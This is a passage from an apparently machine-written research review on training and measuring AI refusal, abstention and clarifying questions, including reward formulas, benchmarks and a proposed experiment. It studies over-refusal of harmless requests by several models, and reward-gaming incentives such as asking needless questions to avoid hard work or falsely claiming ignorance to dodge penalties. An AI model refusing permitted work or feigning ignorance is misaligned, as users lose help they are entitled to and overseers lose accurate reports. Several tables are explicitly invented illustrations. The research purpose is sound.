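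Later methods also reward individual questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives one reward for how well a question draws out the missing fact and another for asking only when something is missing. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) estimates how well the conversation will go after each question and penalises questions that make no progress. Rewarding each question helps identify which ones were useful in a long conversation, but it requires a reference list of what the user left out, which is easy to write for a benchmark but hard to get for real conversations.

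### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made the models sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues report that o3 gave full calculations in response to a question about igniting fireworks but refused a reworded version that asked for the same information.

OpenAI switched to safe completions for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives a score *s* for how well a response complies with the safety policy, and another gives a score *h* for how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. When the model can't do what the user asked, a clear explanation or a safe alternative also raises *h*.

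| Response to a dangerous request | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The scores in the table are invented, but they show that the stock refusal loses because a more useful response can be just as safe.

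Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other model on other requests. On clearly malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a plain refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. But human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also found the safe-completion model more helpful, in 53% of comparisons against 30% for the other model. They rated 90% of its responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

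The model's mistakes also became less serious. About 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 43% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Yuan and colleagues tested only safety-related prompts. Their reward has no term for whether a response is true, so a confident false answer to a harmless question could score 1 if the helpfulness grader missed the error. Safe-completion training replaces the reward for refusing, but a developer still needs a separate reward for abstaining when the model is uncertain.

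A separate reward is easier to add with rule-based rewards, an earlier OpenAI method. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as splitting a policy into clauses and using them to give detailed feedback. A developer could also write clauses for uncertainty, such as "names the missing file" or "doesn't claim to lack a tool it has". Each clause needs its own tests, and even a long list may leave some cases uncovered.

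### Combining the rewards

The simplest way to combine rewards is to train a separate reward model for each behaviour and add up the scores. Each model needs its own labelled data and has to score every response during training. The developer also has to choose how to weight the scores.

Adding scores can also bring back the shared bonus. Suppose a slightly overcautious safety model gives 0.9 to a harmless medical answer and 1 to any refusal. If the safety score has a weight of 3, refusing earns a bonus of 0.3 even though the question is harmless. Multiplying the scores avoids most of this problem, since a useless refusal has a low helpfulness score and earns little however safe it is. But multiplication only works if rewards are never negative. If a wrong answer earns −3 and is also unsafe, multiplying by a safety score of 0 would raise its reward to 0.

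Another approach turns safety into a limit. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises

helpfulness − μ × (average harm − limit),

and raises the weight μ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it while harm is below. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and doesn't have to guess the weight. The disadvantage is that the limit applies to an average, so a few terrible responses can hide among many safe ones. The average also depends on the training prompts, and adding more dangerous ones would raise μ for every prompt.

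*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) applies the same technique to clarifying questions from coding assistants. It limits the average number of questions per task, and counts each question separately so that a model can't get around the limit by asking five in one message.

Routing gives each type of prompt its own reward. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used routing to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable maths problems. On unsolvable problems, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. On solvable ones, it earned 1 for the right answer. They also varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to a solvable problem, and tested the models on questions from several fields.

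| Penalty for a needless "I don't know" | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| None | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 23% | 64% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |

Without a penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. With a penalty of 1, that share fell to roughly its original level, and the model still identified the missing information far more often than before training.

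The method preserves performance on answerable questions compared with the original model, as Liang and colleagues conclude. But when they ran the training without any unanswerable questions, the model got 68% of answerable questions right and declined almost none, so teaching it to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The reward for explanations also added less than the design suggests. Removing it lowered the share of correct explanations only from 55% to 50%, because the model had learned most of what it knew about explaining from the example responses it saw before reinforcement learning.

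Routing requires a label for every training prompt. Liang and colleagues could get labels easily because their unsolvable problems were altered versions of solvable ones, but ordinary requests aren't constructed this way. Prompts that raise more than one problem also need more than one reward.

Much of this effort may be unnecessary for most prompts. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that truthfulness and helpfulness favour the same response in most training examples and conflict in only a small subset. Its method detects those conflicts and adjusts the strength of training on them. The paper reports that the resulting models are more truthful and strike a good balance with helpfulness. It doesn't cover safety refusals, where conflicts may be more common. If conflicts are rare there too, a developer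 could use the expensive labels and separate rewards only for the prompts where they make a difference.

### When a prompt gets the wrong reward

Even careful labels contain errors. Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable maths problems into unanswerable ones, and a check of 300 examples found that 87% of the changes were correct. If a problem labelled unanswerable still has a solution, the model gets a reward for saying "I don't know" and none for solving it.

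Sending a dangerous prompt to the abstention reward is much worse. If the system classes a question about making poison as an ordinary factual question, an accurate answer earns the full point, and training makes the model better at giving it. A safer design checks every response against the safety policy, whatever the prompt's type. Any serious violation gets the lowest reward, and the other rewards apply only to responses that pass. This adds a grading step for each response, and mistakes in that step could cause over-refusal, but those mistakes would not depend on how the prompt was routed.

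### Questions as a way to avoid work

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a difficult coding task. If a grader gives 0.5 to any sensible question, asking one earns more on average than trying the task, even if the answer won't help. The grader may not notice that the answer won't help, because questions about hard tasks tend to sound reasonable.

Rewarding the final result removes this incentive. If the model's chance of success is still 20% after the user replies, asking the question has only lowered its expected reward by *c*. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) likewise gives credit for good questions only if the final answer is correct. A model could still earn that credit by asking a needless question before an easy task, unless the score for question quality prevents it. Success rates alone would not reveal needless questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), two models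 often worked out what the user wanted but scored poorly once the benchmark subtracted penalties, including one for asking questions.

### "I don't know" as a way to avoid refusing

Separate rewards can also give a model a reason to lie about why it is declining. Suppose a developer penalises over-refusal, and the model thinks a request has a 20% chance of being harmful:

- Complying earns 1 if the request is harmless and −5 if it is harmful, for an average of −0.2.
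- Refusing earns 1 if the request is harmful and −0.5 if it is harmless, which also averages −0.2.
- "I don't know" earns 0 either way.

The model scores highest by claiming ignorance, even if it knows the answer. The developer would see fewer refusals and more apparent humility, and might take both as improvements. The opposite can happen with a difficult medical question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and the safety grader rewards caution, "I can't give medical advice" may score higher than admitting ignorance.

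A developer should penalise "I don't know" only when the model can answer correctly. Penalising every "I don't know" would stop the false ones but also bring back guessing. The developer can check whether the model can answer by making it do so. Che and colleagues did this to show that their model could still correctly answer questions it was declining. Pan and colleagues' reward gives "I don't know" −1 when all of the model's attempts are right and 1 when all are wrong.

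The check needs several attempts at each question, and the developer has to repeat it as the model learns. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses per question before training to find out which questions their model couldn't answer, then rewarded abstention on those. This worked slightly worse than the simple three-valued reward, which they attributed to the model's knowledge changing during training. The check also needs a known right answer. On an open-ended question about a sensitive subject, where a model has the most reason to feign ignorance, a grader can only judge whether the claim of ignorance is believable.

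## Measuring whether the behaviours are separate

A developer who changes how often a model refuses also needs to measure how often it abstains, asks questions and admits its limits. Most benchmarks cover only one of these behaviours, so they can show whether training changed the intended behaviour but not whether it changed the others.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions that differ by only a few words, such as how to kill a person. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe questions but fails the unsafe ones.

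Three of XSTest's ten types of safe question, 75 questions in all, have no real answer. For example, one question asks for James Bond's social security number, and Röttger and colleagues count the reply that he doesn't have one as compliance. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, nearly always with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". XSTest can therefore detect some confusion between objection and uncertainty, if the judge distinguishes refusing from saying that the information doesn't exist.

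XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions. They had one language model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones, then had three other models vote on whether the results were safe. This gave them 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts as a check. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between how often a model refused harmful prompts and how often it refused safe ones was 0.89. A general tendency to decline would produce such a pattern, but a comparison of different models can't show that training one behaviour changed the other.

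Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a harder test of about 1,100 harmless prompts in 44 categories. Models refused 40% of these prompts on average, compared with 12% on XSTest and 6% on OR-Bench. The rate is high partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had refused, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are refused. Their judge scores safe partial help separately from refusal. Mistral-7B fully complied with 82% of the prompts and partly helped with another 17%. Counting partial help as refusal would have raised its over-refusal rate from under 1% to 18%.

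These scores are from early 2025 or before. A May 2026 benchmark of biology prompts is also called *RefusalBench*, but it is unrelated to the document-based test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign prompts in the biology benchmark. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate over that whole benchmark rose from 0.6% to 87% when the prompts were framed differently, so a score from a single framing can be badly misleading.

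### Benchmarks for abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary information, such as a question about how much prednisone to give a dog that doesn't mention the dog's weight, when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The others have false premises, unknown or outdated answers, unclear intent, or answers that depend on personal opinion. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The datasets also contain answerable questions, to catch over-abstention.

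Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate, but abstention was 24% lower on average. The researchers also followed an open model through its training stages. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then got worse when reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. This is direct evidence of a side effect, because each comparison starts from the same underlying model.

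Later studies found similar problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution, but their output often omits this. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots. The models abstained in 41% of cases where the object was missing but only 2.6% where the instruction could refer to several objects, and more reasoning effort did not help.

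Some of the latest models have the opposite problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often eight models abstained on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, both with the right answer among the options and with a wrong one in its place. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra would have scored well on a test with only the unanswerable versions, although most of its abstentions had little to do with whether the right answer was there. Some of these abstentions may still have been honest, since a model that doesn't know the subject should abstain either way.

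*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that study satellite images, gives better evidence of over-abstention. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 answerable questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of them right every time. Astra usually declined such questions after two or three tool calls, often without looking at an image.

Caution also made Astra's answers more reliable. On 41 questions that required a map, it answered 42% of the time, and 98% of those answers were right. GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of the time, and 78% of its answers were right. Over all attempts, Astra was right 41% of the time and wrong less than 1%, while Sol was right 72% of the time and wrong 20%. Under the scoring rule for factual questions, Astra scores higher than Sol only if the developer wants a model to be more than about 61% confident before it answers.

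### Benchmarks for clarifying questions

VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, starts from 250 complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant. Each request also has two vaguer versions, one with an unclear goal and one that lacks details as well. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". A simulated user reveals a missing detail only if the model asks about it.

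| Model | Asked when the goal was unclear | Asked when details were missing too | Asked when the request was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

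The last column is needed to interpret the others. The prompt made Qwen ask far more questions, but about as often for complete requests as for vague ones, while training taught it to tell the two apart.

Models may recognise ambiguity even when they don't ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that most of the ten older models they tested identified 60 to 80% of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When simply given the questions to answer, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time.

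### What each benchmark would miss

| Benchmark | What it scores | Interference it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | A model starts to guess at facts it doesn't know |
| FalseReject | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | A model also becomes more willing to meet harmful requests |
| AbstentionBench | Declining to answer when a question has no clear answer | A model says "I don't know" where it used to ask a useful question |
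| VagueBench | Questions about vague and complete requests | A model asks for details of a harmful request instead of refusing it |

The AbstentionBench judge counts both clarifying questions and "I don't know" as abstention, so replacing one with the other leaves the score unchanged. VagueBench excludes unsafe requests. The VagueBench paper also reports its trained model's results on six benchmarks of coding, maths, reasoning and knowledge, but these would not reveal a change in safety refusals.

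CoCoNot includes requests from both families and contrast prompts, so researchers can use it to detect interference if they report each category separately. A developer could also run several of the narrower benchmarks before and after every training run. This would cover more behaviours, but the benchmarks use different judges and definitions of refusal, so the changes would be hard to compare.

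### Four measures

Four measures can together show whether the behaviours are separate. Itai and colleagues calculated the first two from their matched pairs:

1. The rate of declining where warranted is the share of prompts with a given reason to decline that the model does decline.
2. The rate of declining where unwarranted is the share of that reason's contrast examples that it declines.
3. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.
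4. Reason agreement is the share of warranted refusals, abstentions and questions in which the stated reason is one that really applies.

The first two should always appear together, because if both rise by the same amount, the model has become more reluctant without getting better at recognising when to decline.

To calculate calibration error, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group *b*, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then weight it by the group's share of all *N* answers:

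calibration error = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in 50 answers and gets 35 right, and is 60% confident in another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is their average, 5 points. For this measure, the evaluator should make the model answer every question, including those it would normally decline. Otherwise, declining hard questions would change the calibration error just by changing which answers count. A low error also doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence can't help it decide which questions to decline.

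Reason agreement is also incomplete without the first measure. Suppose a model declines 80 of 100 vague requests. It asks for the missing detail in 60 cases, gives a stock refusal in 15 and claims to lack an ability in 5. Its rate of declining is 80% and its reason agreement is 75%, but only 60 of the 100 users get the question they need.

### A table of cross-effects

To look for interference, a developer can train a separate copy of the same model on each behaviour, then measure all the behaviours in every copy. The numbers below are invented. The first row gives starting rates, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

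| Behaviour trained | Vague: asks | Unanswerable: abstains | Beyond its ability: says so | Harmful: refuses | Harmless look-alike: refuses | Answerable: declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 40% | 62% | 70% | 73% | 15% | 5% |
| Asking clarifying questions | +30 | −3 | 0 | −6 | −4 | +1 |
| Abstaining | −7 | +20 | +4 | +8 | +5 | +11 |
| Admitting a lack of ability | −1 | +3 | +18 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
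| Refusing harmful requests | −9 | +3 | +5 | +20 | +12 | +4 |
| Answering harmless look-alikes | +1 | −12 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −1 |
| Ordinary instructions only | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The diagonal from +30 to −10 contains the intended effects. Training the model to answer harmless look-alikes cut over-refusal from 15% to 5%, but also cut abstention from 62% to 50%. The last row is a control, in which the model received the same amount of training on ordinary instructions. Abstention fell by 2 points in the control, so about 10 of the 12 points lost are due to training on the look-alikes.

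Reading down the columns shows which behaviour is most affected by training on the others. Clarifying questions became less common after training on either abstention or safety refusals, perhaps because the model learned to end the conversation instead. Training on abstention raised safety refusals by 8 points, while training on safety refusals raised abstention by only 3, so a developer can't infer one effect from the other.

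The 8-point rise in safety refusals is interference, even though it looks like an improvement. If the developer later trains the model to abstain less, those refusals may disappear as well.

A large change in a rare behaviour can look small in percentage points. Abstention training raised the rate of declining from 62% to 82% on unanswerable questions and from 5% to 16% on answerable ones. In log-odds, these are increases of 1.0 and 1.3, so the model simply became more reluctant to answer questions in general.

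Son and colleagues' experiments partly fill two rows of such a table, the ones for training on knowledge and on safety, but leave empty the columns for clarifying questions and statements about ability.

### How one refusal rate can hide interference

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts before and after an update, with these invented results:

| Prompts | Number | Declined before | Declined after |
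|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Unanswerable | 200 | 124 | 100 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 200 | 20 | 44 |
| Ordinary | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 332 | 332 |

The overall refusal rate is 33.2% both times, but abstention has fallen from 62% to 50% and over-refusal has risen from 10% to 22%. The model now guesses at 24 more questions it can't answer and refuses 24 more requests it should meet. The refusal rate on harmful prompts, which a safety team would probably check separately, hasn't changed either.

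Accuracy scores can mix refusal with ability in the same way. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate environments in text. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%, nearly always with a notice about restrictions on cyber content. Both models scored about 37% on the items they answered. If refusals count as failures, Fable 5 scores about 7% and Fable 5.1 about 22%, which makes the newer model look three times as capable, although most of the difference comes from refusing less.

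Leaving refusals out only partly solves the problem, because each model is then tested on a different set of questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 came last of four models on the benchmarks where it often refused, but first when the researchers counted only the questions it answered. On one benchmark, it missed 258 medical exam questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. Those 215 were probably not too hard for Fable 5, but we can't conclude from its score on the rest that it would have answered them correctly.

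### When the judge is wrong

Researchers usually have a language model or a trained classifier label the responses, often only as refusal or compliance. Joad and colleagues checked WildGuard, a widely used classifier, against three human annotators on 450 responses to XSTest prompts. WildGuard agreed with the annotators on 96.3% of the 401 responses they labelled unanimously, while a search for stock phrases agreed on 90%. Over all 450 responses, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time, so it must have matched on only about a third of the 49 responses where the annotators disagreed.

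In one disputed response, the model was asked where to take a friend for dinner and replied by asking what food the friend likes. In another, the model said that as an AI it couldn't give specific advice about bed bugs, then offered general information. WildGuard labelled both as refusals. Joad and colleagues consider such cases ambiguous rather than systematic errors, which is reasonable for a study of refusal, but a study of interference has to distinguish these responses. If a judge labels 30% of clarifying questions as refusals, a model that asks them in response to 60% of vague requests instead of 40% will appear to refuse 6 percentage points more of those requests.

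A judge's errors can also make interference look smaller. The AbstentionBench judge was 88% accurate when checked against human labels. If it is equally likely to mislabel an abstention or an answer, a true fall in abstention from 62% to 50% will look like a fall from 59% to 50%.

Su and Cardie's judge records separately whether a response answers, refuses or asks a question, so one response can have more than one label. A developer could add labels for admitting ignorance and for stating a lack of ability, then have people check a sample of each kind of response. Checking each kind matters because a judge can be 95% accurate overall and still mislabel most clarifying questions if they are rare.

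### The experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether a shared signal causes interference, researchers would need to change the signal and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose one starting model and a set of prompts that covers every reason to decline, with contrast examples.
2. Write a fixed set of responses to each prompt, including a helpful answer, a stock refusal and a response that gives the right reason for declining.
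3. In the shared arm, give all responses that decline one label, and the same reward whenever declining is warranted. In the separate arm, label each reason and reward only the kind of response that fits it.
4. Train both arms with the same amount of compute, and repeat each with several random seeds.
5. Train all the resulting models further on the same harmful prompts, with each arm keeping its own kind of label and reward.
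6. Compare how much the other behaviours changed once refusals of harmful prompts had risen by the same amount in both arms.

Without the last condition, the separate arm could show less interference simply because it had learned less about safety. The main outcome should be how often the models decline unanswerable and answerable questions. Reason agreement will almost certainly be worse in the shared arm because its training doesn't reward choosing the right reason, so worse agreement alone would not show interference.

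Two more arms, one with only separate labels and one with only separate rewards, would show which of the two matters. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each model would then write its own responses, so they could keep only the prompts and compute the same.

If abstention changes equally in both arms, the cause is probably the training data or overlap within the network, and separate signals won't prevent the change. If abstention changes much more in the shared-signal arm, the shared signal is the cause.

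The number of test prompts needed depends on the size of the effect. To detect a change from rate *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

prompts. For a difference in abstention between 62% and 50%, that is about 265 unanswerable prompts. With the 88% accurate judge it is about 465, and for a difference of only 4 points it is about 2,350 even with a perfect judge. Testing both arms on the same prompts can reduce these numbers. If 20% of prompts get an abstention only in the first arm and 8% only in the second, about 150 prompts are enough to detect the 12-point difference. Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor substitute for having more of them. The 92% refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.7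 comes from 12 benign prompts, each tried five times.

More prompts also don't reduce random variation between training runs. If abstention varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, three runs per arm leave a standard error of about 4 points in the difference. That might be enough to detect a 12-point effect, but detecting a 4-point effect would take about 25 runs per arm. Researchers should also choose the main comparison in advance. The table of cross-effects has 25 unintended effects, so testing each at the 5% level would produce one or two false alarms on average even without interference.

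The closest experiment to this one for labels is Jain and colleagues' work on refusal tokens. On XSTest, which comes from a different source than their training data, separate tokens lowered refusals of harmless prompts by more than 5 points compared with no tokens, and lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by only about half a point. A single shared token lowered refusals of harmless prompts by about 1 point and raised refusals of unsafe prompts by about 1 point. The gap between shared and separate tokens on harmless prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance, even if the judge made no counting errors. XSTest also does not measure whether the models started to guess more often.
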